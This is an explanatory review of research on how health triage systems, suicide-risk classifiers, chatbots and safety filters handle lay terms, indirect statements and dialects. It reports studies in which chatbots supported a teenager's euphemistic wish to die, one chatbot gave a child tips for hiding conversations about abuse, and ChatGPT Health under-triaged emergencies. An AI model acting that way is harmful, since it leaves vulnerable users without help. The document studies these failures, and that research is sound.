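Regional terms cause similar problems. *Evaluation of Controlled Vocabulary Resources for Development of a Consumer Entry Vocabulary* (Patrick, Monga and colleagues, 2001) gives examples from the speech of some African Americans, such as "low blood" for anaemia and "the blood disease" for cancer. A doctor who didn't know these terms could easily confuse them. The paper also cites a study in which people who said they had "sugar" were more likely than people who said "diabetes" to consider their condition curable and not serious. Translating "sugar" as "diabetes" gives the right disease but loses a clue that the person may not be treating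 it.

Patrick and colleagues added entries from the *Dictionary of American Regional English* to UMLS to see how much folk terms would help. They then took pairs of diabetes terms, one from patients' writing and one from doctors', that people would expect to be linked. Even with the added entries, UMLS connected only about 23% of the pairs.

Professionals can also be wrong about what a folk term means. In the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis, some participants heard that they had "bad blood". An official later said he had understood this to be the community's word for syphilis, but a survivor said he had never heard it used that way. Someone who knows a term only from a dictionary could make the same mistake when adding it to a vocabulary, which is a reason to ask the people who use it.

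Coverage is difficult to measure for a related reason. Park and colleagues analysed diabetes posts on a blogging site and a question-and-answer site, using software that could find only medical concepts already in UMLS. The consumer vocabulary covered 73.5–80% of the concepts found, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records, covered 84.9–95.9%. A folk term missing from UMLS would not have lowered either score, so SNOMED CT's higher coverage may not mean that it captures everyday language better.

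### Finding new terms automatically

Medicine constantly produces new names for drugs, tests and illnesses, and *Computer-Assisted Update of a Consumer Health Vocabulary* notes that many enter everyday speech. Checking candidate terms by hand is too slow to keep up. Ibrahim and colleagues found that MedlinePlus's list of lay terms, though updated every year, gained only 28 concepts between 2018 and 2020.

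They tried to speed this up with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program called GloVe calculates each word's numbers from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They ran it on posts from MedHelp, a health forum where someone might write "head spinning a little" instead of "dizziness". For each medical concept, they started from one known lay term and looked for the words with the most similar numbers. If "tummy" and "belly" both tend to appear near "ache" and "bloated", the program could propose one as a synonym for the other.

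The forum text contained only about 1.4 million words, which is small for this method. GloVe alone reached an F1 score of 48.4. Adding related words from WordNet, a general database of English, raised the average to 61. The test checked only whether the program recovered lay terms already in the vocabularies. It would have counted a new lay term as an error, so the scores may understate how useful the method is. Still, a person has to check the proposals, because words with opposite meanings, such as "gain" and "loss", also appear in similar contexts.

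Some of these problems take a different form in other languages, such as Chinese. Hou, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Mining and standardizing chinese consumer health terms*, collected 1,036 lay names for diseases from forum questions and patient education articles, and matched them to 480 medical terms. Many were abbreviations, such as 心梗 for 心肌梗死 (heart attack). Others were common typing errors. People searching for information on strokes often wrote 脑埂 instead of 脑梗, an abbreviation for a blocked artery in the brain. The two characters 埂 and 梗 look similar, but exact matching would miss the error.

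One lay term can also stand for several conditions. "Three highs" (三高) means high blood pressure, high blood sugar and high blood fats, so a vocabulary that allows only one match per term would lose two of them. Keshan disease, a heart condition named after a Chinese county, had no exact match in the professional vocabulary, and the annotators filed it under heart muscle diseases in general.

The Chinese list covers diseases from only four hospital departments, and more than half of its terms appeared in articles that experts had written for patients. Experts chose the plain words in those articles, and patients may use different ones themselves.

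### From searching to detecting danger

Some of these findings are about language, so they should hold for any system that reads patients' messages. Most unfamiliar lay terms have a medical equivalent, some everyday words are ambiguous without context, and people use different words with an institution than with their peers. A triage service would therefore do better to collect phrases from its own patients' messages than to rely on a list from a search engine's logs.

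The measured benefits are harder to apply to harm classifiers. Although 42% of reworded searches returned better results, a classifier would not necessarily catch 42% more emergencies. People can see when a search fails and try other words, but patients usually don't know when a classifier has missed the danger in their message.

Research on medical records is even further removed from this problem, because it mostly concerns translating professional language into lay language. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of the 19,503 medical terms in a set of hospital notes were missing from the consumer vocabulary. The missing terms included "focal motor deficit" and "urethrorectal fistula", which patients rarely type. This gap matters to people reading their records, but it is weak evidence of how many lay descriptions of danger are missing.

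Recognising a concept is also only part of judging danger. "My baby is having a fit" and "What causes fits in babies?" both match the concept of a seizure, but only the first describes an emergency. Outside medicine, developers would first have to agree on a catalogue of professional concepts for threats or abuse before they could link everyday words to them, whereas medicine already had such a catalogue.

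### An emergency triage system in India

Noora Health, a non-profit, helps train families in Indian district hospitals to care for mothers and newborns. After they go home, families can send questions over WhatsApp, and nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that helps the nurses find emergencies. The classifier uses a vocabulary of lay phrases, so it could show whether such a vocabulary helps detect danger.

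The organisation's first system gave a large language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. Staff had to read the model's explanations one by one to find out why it made mistakes. They also had to repeat a full evaluation whenever they changed the instructions, in case the change made something else worse.

The new system uses a language model to identify symptoms and fixed rules to decide which are emergencies. Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha" ("the baby isn't moving"). The language model translates the message into English, then uses a vocabulary written by clinicians, which links 745 phrases to 184 standard symptoms, to record it as "reduced fetal movement". It also records any context, such as the stage of pregnancy. An ordinary program then applies the clinicians' rules. Reduced movement is an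 emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, so the program flags this message.

Under 141 of the 231 rules, a single symptom such as a seizure is enough to make the message an emergency. The other 90 also depend on a second symptom or on the patient's situation. For example, burning during urination is an emergency for a pregnant woman only if she also has a fever.

Jagga and colleagues tested the system on 427 real messages in seven languages. Most of the messages were typed in Latin letters, which makes Indian languages harder for language models. Two clinicians had labelled each message independently, and the senior clinician's label was used when they disagreed. They agreed on 83% of the larger set that the test messages came from. In the test set, 147 messages were emergencies.

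The researchers compared four versions, all using the same language model and the same English translations. The counts in the table were calculated from their published percentages.

| Version | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: language model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 | 0.565 |
| Language model with the rules | 123 | 24 | 87 | 0.837 |
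| New system without context from the message | 119 | 28 | 71 | 0.810 |
| Full new system | 119 | 28 | 73 | 0.810 |

The full system caught 36 more emergencies than the old one but also raised 29 more false alarms. The old language model caught 40 more when it was given only the rules, without the vocabulary or the separate program to apply them. The difference between 36 and 40 could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions' recall overlap widely (0.741–0.871 and 0.776–0.891). The researchers therefore credit the improvement to the rules.

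This makes sense if the old system failed mainly because its standard for an emergency differed from the clinicians'. The labels followed Noora Health's own protocol, which the rules spell out but the list of danger signs did not. The old model may have correctly interpreted the wording of many messages it missed, in which case a vocabulary could not have helped with them.

The test does not show that lay vocabularies are useless, however, because the version with only the rules both lacks the vocabulary and lets the language model make the final decision. The vocabulary could have improved the full system's results while the stricter program made them worse. Translation may also have reduced the need for the vocabulary in every version by turning local expressions into standard English before they reached the classifier. A clearer test would run the full system with and without the 745 phrases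 and report results separately for the messages that contain them.

Recall also varied between languages, from 0.87 in Telugu to 0.73 in Punjabi. There were only 11 emergencies in Punjabi, so a single message changes recall by nine percentage points, and the difference between languages may not be a real service gap.

The new design's main advantage is that staff can see where a mistake happened. In one message from the validation set, used for development, a family wrote that the date for an operation had passed and nine months were complete. The system missed the emergency because its vocabulary had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy. In another, the model correctly recorded severe high blood pressure in a pregnant woman, but the relevant rule applied only to women enrolled in the high-risk category. A clinician can fix the first problem by adding a symptom and a rule, and the second by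 widening a rule. However, the system cannot catch an emergency whose symptom is missing from the vocabulary. The full system also costs about 50% more per message than the language model with the rules.

Noora Health put the system into service in June 2026. It has since processed 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%). Clinicians have added 48 rules without help from the engineers. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. Everyday messages are probably easier than the test messages, since the system flagged 45% of the test messages. Nurses may also leave some false alarms uncorrected, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure.

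The nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before. This is encouraging, but they can only report the misses they notice, and the old system missed 44% of the emergencies in the test. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service to find out whether it improves patients' health.

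## Are emergencies, suicidal thoughts and abuse recognised in everyday words?

Noora Health tested its system on real messages, which varied in wording, language and medical problem at the same time. Other researchers have isolated the effect of wording by writing the same case in several ways.

Everyday language can be difficult for a classifier because a message may contain unfamiliar words, or may use common words without stating the danger.

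| | Danger stated | Danger implied |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | "I want to kill myself." | "The world would be better off without me." |
| Unfamiliar words | "Nan's dropsy is worse and she can't get her breath." | "Since his apoplexy, Grandad keeps giving his things away." |

Adding words to a classifier's vocabulary can help with Nan's message but not with "The world would be better off without me", because all the words in that sentence are already in its vocabulary. Most studies of everyday language test implied danger or a change of tone, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar words.

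### The same symptoms in a different tone

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with ten physicians. They asked three questions about each case: should the patient manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the patient need a test or referral? They treated the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text as the correct answer.

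GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote messages from a Reddit medical forum and from a partly synthetic set of cancer cases. The "colourful" version added words such as "really" and "very", and the "uncertain" version added phrases such as "I think" and "maybe".

On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. The colourful version lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Physicians' accuracy also fell, from 88–90% on the originals in those two collections to about 84%. Part of that fall is an artefact, because each physician who read an original had also voted on its correct answer.

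Because a rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Across four rewrites, two that changed the tone and two that swapped or removed the patient's gender, physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.

The models mostly erred towards unnecessary care, the less dangerous mistake, and often did so more after the rewrites. Qwen2.5-32B, however, made more harmful errors after some rewrites when deciding who could manage at home. The benchmark can't show whether a model underestimates urgency, because one question covers a clinic, urgent care and the emergency department together. A model that sent a heart attack patient to a routine appointment would still be marked correct.

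The experiment also doesn't test lay vocabulary. In one example, the colourful rewrite only changed "My arms sometimes hurt" to "My arms really sometimes hurt". If a word with almost no medical meaning can change a decision, a lay term probably can too. An earlier paper, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also found that language style changed models' treatment recommendations more than it changed clinicians'.

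Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, changed the text much more. They had a language model turn lists of symptoms into 3,600 sets of three patient descriptions, one clean, one moderately noisy and one very noisy. They trained three small language models to diagnose the disease from clean descriptions and tested them on all three kinds of description.

| Model | Clean | Moderately noisy | Very noisy |
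|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| ClinicalBERT (trained on medical notes) | 97.9% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 97.1% | 92.5% | 87.1% |

Diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points between the clean and the very noisy text, but lay words probably did not cause the drop. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis mentions "dents" in the nails, where a doctor would write "pitting", but "dents" is already in the clean version. The noisy versions add hesitations, dropped letters ("gettin'") and digressions about a sunburn and a cat. The very noisy one also adds itching and hives, which could point to a different disease. The models had seen no noisy text in training, and the test did not measure whether they recognised urgency.

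### Suicidal thoughts, stated and implied

Suicide researchers distinguish explicit statements, such as "I want to kill myself", from implicit ones. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) compared how well classifiers find each kind. The mostly explicit posts came from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, and the harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. The implicit posts were 1,605 texts that other researchers had generated with language models.

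The team trained BERT on the Reddit posts and gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini written instructions instead of training them. They also built a two-stage system in which BERT classifies short posts when its confidence is high. Three language models with different instructions vote on all other posts, and BERT breaks ties. The last column of the table was calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

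| System | Recall, mostly explicit | Recall, implicit | Harmless Reddit posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7% | 88.5% | 2% |
| GPT-5, balanced instructions | 84.8% | 51.7% | 14% |
| GPT-5, told to flag when in doubt | 99.98% | 99.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced instructions | 90.5% | 94.0% | 6% |
| Two-stage system | 98.7% | 99.9% | 4% |

BERT missed about 3% of the suicidal Reddit posts and 12% of the implicit ones. GPT-5 with balanced instructions missed almost half of the implicit posts. When told to flag anything doubtful, it caught nearly all of them but also flagged most of the harmless posts.

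Unfamiliar words probably didn't cause these misses. On a standard readability scale, where a higher score means shorter words and sentences, the implicit posts scored 78 and the Reddit posts 69. Length may have mattered more for BERT. The implicit posts averaged 420 tokens, but BERT processed at most 256 tokens of a post, so it may never have received the sentence that revealed the danger.

The two-stage system's recall of 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because every implicit post in the test was suicidal and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A harder test would include harmless posts that resemble the implicit ones, such as a teenager's joke that an exam is killing them. GPT-4o-mini did better on the implicit posts than on the Reddit ones, so implied danger is not always harder to detect. The difficulty depends largely on the model and its instructions.

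Other studies mostly agree that indirect statements are a weak point. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and rated how five language models replied. The models were generally reliable when a crisis was explicit but handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. However, GPT-4o-mini decided which messages described a crisis, so if it missed a very indirect one, the study could not count the other models' failures on that message.

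Live services also struggle to know what they miss. Supportiv, an American company, runs small group chats in which a classifier alerts human moderators to suicidal messages. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) examined 169,181 of these chats in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*. They note that distressed people often use slang, idioms and jokes, which classifiers can misread.

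The classifier flagged suicidal thoughts before the moderators did in 78% of cases without current intent and 81% of cases with it. Its labels matched the moderators' 90.3% of the time. But if a joke misled both, the case would not appear in these figures. All the researchers are current or former Supportiv employees.

Indirect speech is a particular concern with young people. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American service Crisis Text Line, reports that chatbots do worse when a disclosure is indirect, ambiguous or spread over several messages. In one study, researchers posing as a teenage girl used a euphemism for dying made up of common words, saying she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the wish.

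The review found that chatbots have become better at answering explicit statements from simulated teenagers. None of the studies it covers used real conversations between young people and chatbots. Adults wrote the test messages, so the messages may lack current teenage slang, much as the physicians' scripts for Medicaid patients contained too few colloquialisms. A study could separate the effects of slang and indirectness by writing each disclosure in all four ways shown in the first table and comparing recall, but none of the studies described here does this.

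### Arabic helpline calls, with and without translation

People who call Lebanon's national suicide helpline speak Levantine Arabic, which differs from the formal Arabic of books and news. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translating such calls into English, as Noora Health does with its messages, makes suicide risk harder to detect.

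Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the service. Operators had asked the callers standard questions about suicidal thoughts. A call counted as high-risk if the caller described a method, an intention to act or a plan, and as at-risk if the caller wished to be dead or had general thoughts of suicide. The researchers trained models on the Arabic transcripts of 383 calls and on machine translations of the same calls.

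The main English model caught 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test and raised six false alarms among the other 42. The main Arabic model caught 12 and raised three false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for recall were 67–97% in English and 44–84% in Arabic, so the difference could be due to chance. The two AUCs were close, at 0.93 in English and 0.91 in Arabic, so the Arabic model may also have missed more calls just because its threshold for flagging them was stricter.

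The main English and Arabic models also differed, so a fairer comparison uses the five large language models that the team trained in both languages. For high-risk calls, four of the five had a higher AUC on the English translation. Ma and colleagues suggest that these models have learned from much more English text than Arabic, and that this makes up for what is lost in translation.

This result is encouraging for services whose callers speak a dialect, but it comes from one helpline and one translation model. The researchers checked that each translation covered the whole call, but that doesn't show whether Lebanese expressions for despair kept their meaning. Transcription errors affected both versions, so a local expression that the speech software transcribed wrongly would be missing from both.

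The less severe cases were harder to identify. The main English model had an AUC of 0.87 for at-risk calls, and the Arabic model had 0.82. Ma and colleagues think this is because callers describe a method or plan directly, while a wish to be dead often sounds like general distress. If so, these calls are harder to identify because their meaning is indirect, and translation doesn't change that.

### When plain words are not enough

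A chatbot can also fail to act on a plain statement. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is supposed to show a banner linking to a suicide helpline when a user is at risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a 27-year-old says, "I've thought about taking a lot of pills". The banner appeared in all 16 responses to this case, but in none of 16 when normal objective findings, such as laboratory results, were added.

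The patient's words and the danger were the same in both versions, so vocabulary cannot explain the difference. The added findings may have made the message look like an ordinary medical question, but outsiders cannot see what triggers the banner. In a wider set of 14 suicidal cases, the banner appeared in only four. It appeared in just one of the six cases where the patient had a method in mind, even though having a method increases the danger.

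The same study tested medical triage with 60 cases, each presented in 16 ways. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, describes an asthma case in which the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait. Because the chatbot had already identified the danger, a longer list of lay terms would not have corrected its advice.

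Epocrates' *ChatGPT under‑triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, though it recognised textbook cases such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. Playing down the symptoms made the odds of a less urgent recommendation almost 12 times as high (odds ratio 11.7). People can play down an illness in standard English, so this is another effect of framing.

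These results describe the chatbot at one point in early 2026, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

### When a child mentions abuse

Children who are being hurt often mention it in passing, describe it as happening to a friend, or say it and then take it back. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, argue that AI safety systems are poorly prepared for this because most of their categories cover harmful replies from a chatbot, and none covers signs that someone is harming the user.

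The two researchers collected 174 categories from 17 sources, including guard models, moderation services, child-safety benchmarks and one company's usage policy. Thirty were too vague to classify or had no published definition. They judged that 104 of the other 144 described a model's output, 25 a user's intentions and 15 the user's own situation. Ten of those 15 concerned harm that the AI system might cause, such as emotional dependency, and none concerned harm by another person.

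Some of Egal and Taskin's judgements are debatable. They count OpenAI's violence category as one for output, but developers can also use the service to check users' messages. The category covers content that depicts "death, violence, or physical injury", which could include a child's message about being hit. They also state that OpenAI's self-harm intent category is the only one in a working classifier that concerns the user's own safety. But Nvidia's Aegis has a suicide category that includes "expressions of self-harm intent", and they count this category as one for output.

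A system might therefore flag a child's disclosure of abuse, but only as violent content. This supports a narrower version of the audit's argument, that none of the definitions examined separates a report of being hurt from other violent text. The distinction matters because systems usually respond to a flag by blocking the message or refusing to answer, and a child who has just disclosed abuse needs a different response. The audit did not include Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard, and definitions alone cannot show how often a classifier misses real disclosures.

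Egal and Taskin wrote five conversations and tried each on six chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child asks for help with science homework and mentions being outside until one o'clock because "mums bf was in a mood again". None of the chatbots asked what had happened. Five expressed sympathy and confirmed that the homework was long enough, while the sixth, Grok, only corrected the number of sentences.

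In another conversation, a child asks whether being hit "counts" if the person has been drinking, then says to forget it. Three of the six chatbots dropped the subject, and the others gently said that it still mattered. In a third conversation, the child says that a friend's father pulls her hair and asks how to keep their conversations secret. All six chatbots recognised the harm and suggested getting help, though one also gave tips for hiding the conversations.

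Seven of the 30 responses treated the message as a safety concern and suggested where to get help, and six of those seven came from the conversation about the friend. None met the researchers' highest standard, an open question that lets the child decide what to say next. The scoring was strict, and other raters might have accepted one chatbot's response in another conversation, which asked a child who could not sleep in the dark what would make them feel safe enough to sleep. Thirty responses to invented conversations are also too few to estimate how often chatbots fail.

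Vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause here either. The chatbots that sympathised about the mother's boyfriend had evidently understood "bf" and "in a mood", but they did not treat the remark as a possible sign of danger. On its own it may not have been one, since many adults have bad moods without hurting anyone.

Egal and Taskin want safety tests to include disclosures of abuse, so that companies have to measure how their chatbots respond. They do not propose building a detector for such remarks, partly because harmless complaints about parents are so common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 10,000 messages from children disclose abuse, and that a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 500 false alarms, or more than 50 for every disclosure it caught. Telling the parents about an alert could put the child in more danger if a parent is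 the abuser, and checking every message would intrude on children's privacy.

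## Do classifiers misjudge dialects of languages they know well?

English has more training data than any other language, but most of it is standard English. African American English has its own grammar. For example, "He be walking to school" means that he usually walks, not that he is walking now. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text, partly because automatic filters remove it. A model can therefore learn a great deal of English but very little of this dialect.

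### How African American English came to count as offensive

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled for offensive language. A program estimated from the words of each tweet how likely it was to be African American English. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, those with a higher estimate were more often labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

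The researchers then trained a classifier on these tweets. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that the workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English more typical of white Americans. Yet its accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive. Someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for these speakers.

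An experiment showed that the labels depended on what workers were told or asked to consider. The researchers asked new workers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, 42.5% of the answers about tweets in African American English were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

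In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter collections. One classifier labelled 17.3% of tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other tweets. Nobody had checked these tweets for abuse, so part of the gap could have come from a real difference in how often they were abusive. The researchers therefore also compared tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but one grew. Among tweets with a common insult for women, one classifier labelled 7.4% of those in African American English as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others.

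They suspected that the way people had collected the tweets also contributed to the bias. The collectors had searched for lists of offensive words, some of which speakers of African American English use casually, so the dialect was over-represented in at least one collection. Gathering and labelling more tweets in the same way would have strengthened the bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from using signs of the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives with little loss of performance.

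### Filters for image generators

In *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), Kim, Choi and Kim tested the filters that check requests to image generators. They used 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless descriptions of pictures in standard English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American English, Chicano English (spoken mainly by Mexican Americans), and the colloquial English of Singapore, India and Jamaica, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. The model refused to rewrite some harmful descriptions, and the researchers kept only those it rewrote in all five dialects, so the test may lack some of the most extreme content.

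They tested three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation tool, which many developers use to check text. The table shows the share of prompts each filter flagged, calculated from the published changes.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
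|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T over-flagged Chicano English most, but it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but the filter is meant to catch harmful prompts. The problem was with harmless prompts, where LatentGuard's false-positive rate roughly doubled for African American and Singaporean English.

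OpenAI's tool flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety of English, but it missed more harmful prompts in dialect. It caught about 665 of the 2,216 harmful prompts in standard English, 596 in African American English and 563 in Jamaican English. Dialect accounts for only a small part of its misses, since it missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English. Many of the prompts probably describe a disturbing scene in neutral words, which a tool designed to check language can easily miss.

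The researchers repeated the test of OpenAI's tool in German and Arabic. The share of harmful prompts the tool caught fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The false-positive rate hardly changed in either language.

The image generator produced about equally harmful pictures from standard and dialect prompts when no safety system was active. But PromptGuard, a safety system that adds a learned signal to the text of each prompt, appeared to spoil about 20% of harmless pictures requested in standard English and 40–50% of those requested in dialect. A program measured this by how much worse the picture matched the original description, and it could not distinguish censorship from an ordinary drop in quality.

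### Was it the dialect?

GPT-5.4 might have changed the meaning of some prompts while rewriting them. To check, Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect prompts back into standard English, and compared the results with the originals. Thirteen prompts couldn't be checked because every available model refused to translate them. OpenAI's tool gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict for 98.9% of the rest. A language model gave both the same harm rating on a five-point scale in 94.9% of cases, and another judged the content the same in 98.5%.

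These results make a large change of meaning unlikely, so they support the findings for NSFW-T. They support the findings for OpenAI's tool less strongly, because its recall fell by less than five points in every English dialect. Its classification changed for 2.2% of the harmful prompts after back-translation, so slight changes in meaning could explain part of these smaller drops.

A filter might also react to any unusual text. To test this, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until each misspelt version differed from the original as much as the dialect version did. They measured these differences with CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. If a filter reacted only to unusual text, dialect and typing errors should have had similar effects.

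| Filter and measure | Dialect | Change with typing errors | Change with dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Chicano | −0.1 points | +28.2 points |
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | African American | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| LatentGuard, harmful prompts caught | African American | −3.6 | +15.1 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | African American | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | Jamaican | −2.8 | −4.6 |

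Typing errors had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false positives, so unusual-looking text cannot explain its over-flagging. For OpenAI's tool, typing errors alone produced more than half of the drop in Jamaican English and over a third of the drop in African American English. Dialect itself accounted for about two points of the drop in each.

The test also doesn't show which features of the rewritten prompts affected the scores. In one harmless example, a boy on a skateboard does a "dynamic jump trick" in the original and "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the African American English version. NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The rewrite made the prompt more casual and added slang also used in many other kinds of English. A third version, in casual standard English, would have helped separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

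### Retraining with a few dialect examples

Kim and colleagues then retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the training set at about 4,150 prompts and varied the share in dialect. Each dialect prompt had the same label as its standard English original, so the annotators' prejudices about dialect could not affect the labels.

When all the training prompts were in standard English, the false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap was 5.2 points when 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, and 0.1 points when 1% were (about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect). Training on equal shares of all six varieties eliminated the gap.

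When only 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, the researchers also tried showing the model those prompts more often during training, which reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. Adding a method that focuses on the group the model handles worst reduced it to 2.9. The results varied so much between training runs that even the first improvement is uncertain.

The experiment shows that a lack of dialect examples is enough to cause over-flagging, and that correctly labelled examples can prevent it. This supports the view that scarce data explains many of these errors. But eight examples per dialect may not be enough in practice. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier only had to learn that model's version of each dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart.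 The retrained classifier's errors were almost all false positives, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to reduce misses.

In the older Twitter datasets, by contrast, biased labels were a large part of the problem. Developers need to know whether their labels are biased, because adding dialect examples helps only if the labels are right.

### Can a language model write a dialect?

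In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write interviews and tweets in African American English, then compared them with 272 real interviews and about 110,000 real tweets. The "be" of "he be walking" appeared about 30 times per 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, but the models used it 5 to 14 times. "Ain't" appeared 85 times per 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, 254 times in those written by Google's Gemma 2 and less than once in those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

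The invented interviews also relied on stereotypes, such as absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape from poverty. Rewriting a fixed description leaves less room for such themes, and the three models are older than GPT-5.4. Still, the results are a reason not to assume a model's version of a dialect resembles real speech.

The errors could make a test too hard or too easy. Exaggerated slang might trigger false alarms that real speech would not, but real dialect may be more difficult than the artificial kind. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on reasoning problems. Versions that people had rewritten in African American English lowered the models' scores considerably more than versions produced by fixed grammatical rules. The tokeniser experiment described earlier found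 a small effect from rule-made dialect, so it may underestimate the effect of real dialect.

De Timmerman and colleagues also found that recognising a dialect and writing it are different skills. They gave models excerpts from real conversations between African Americans. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified five grammatical features of the dialect with an average F1 score of 0.91. But when continuing the conversations, it used the dialect less than the other models tested, and all of them used it less than the human speakers. So a model that writes a dialect badly may still understand it, though recognising the grammar doesn't show that it can judge harm expressed in that dialect.

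Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, seem to give a more favourable picture. They asked three fairly small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. Software produced most of the statements. On average, a model's accuracy differed by only about four percentage points between a dialect and the standard variety. However, the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time, so they were almost as unreliable in the standard varieties as in the dialects. Similar accuracy can also hide different errors, because a model may raise more false alarms in a dialect but miss fewer toxic statements.

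### Real messages from Taiwan

*TWGuard* gives evidence from text that people actually wrote. Researchers at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom collected messages to a chatbot and post titles from PTT, a popular online forum. Some Mandarin words differ in meaning between Taiwan and mainland China. 媳婦, for example, usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. Many people in Taiwan also mix in Taiwanese Hokkien, a related language, and may write its words with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. A program that relies only on the characters' Mandarin meanings can misread these words.

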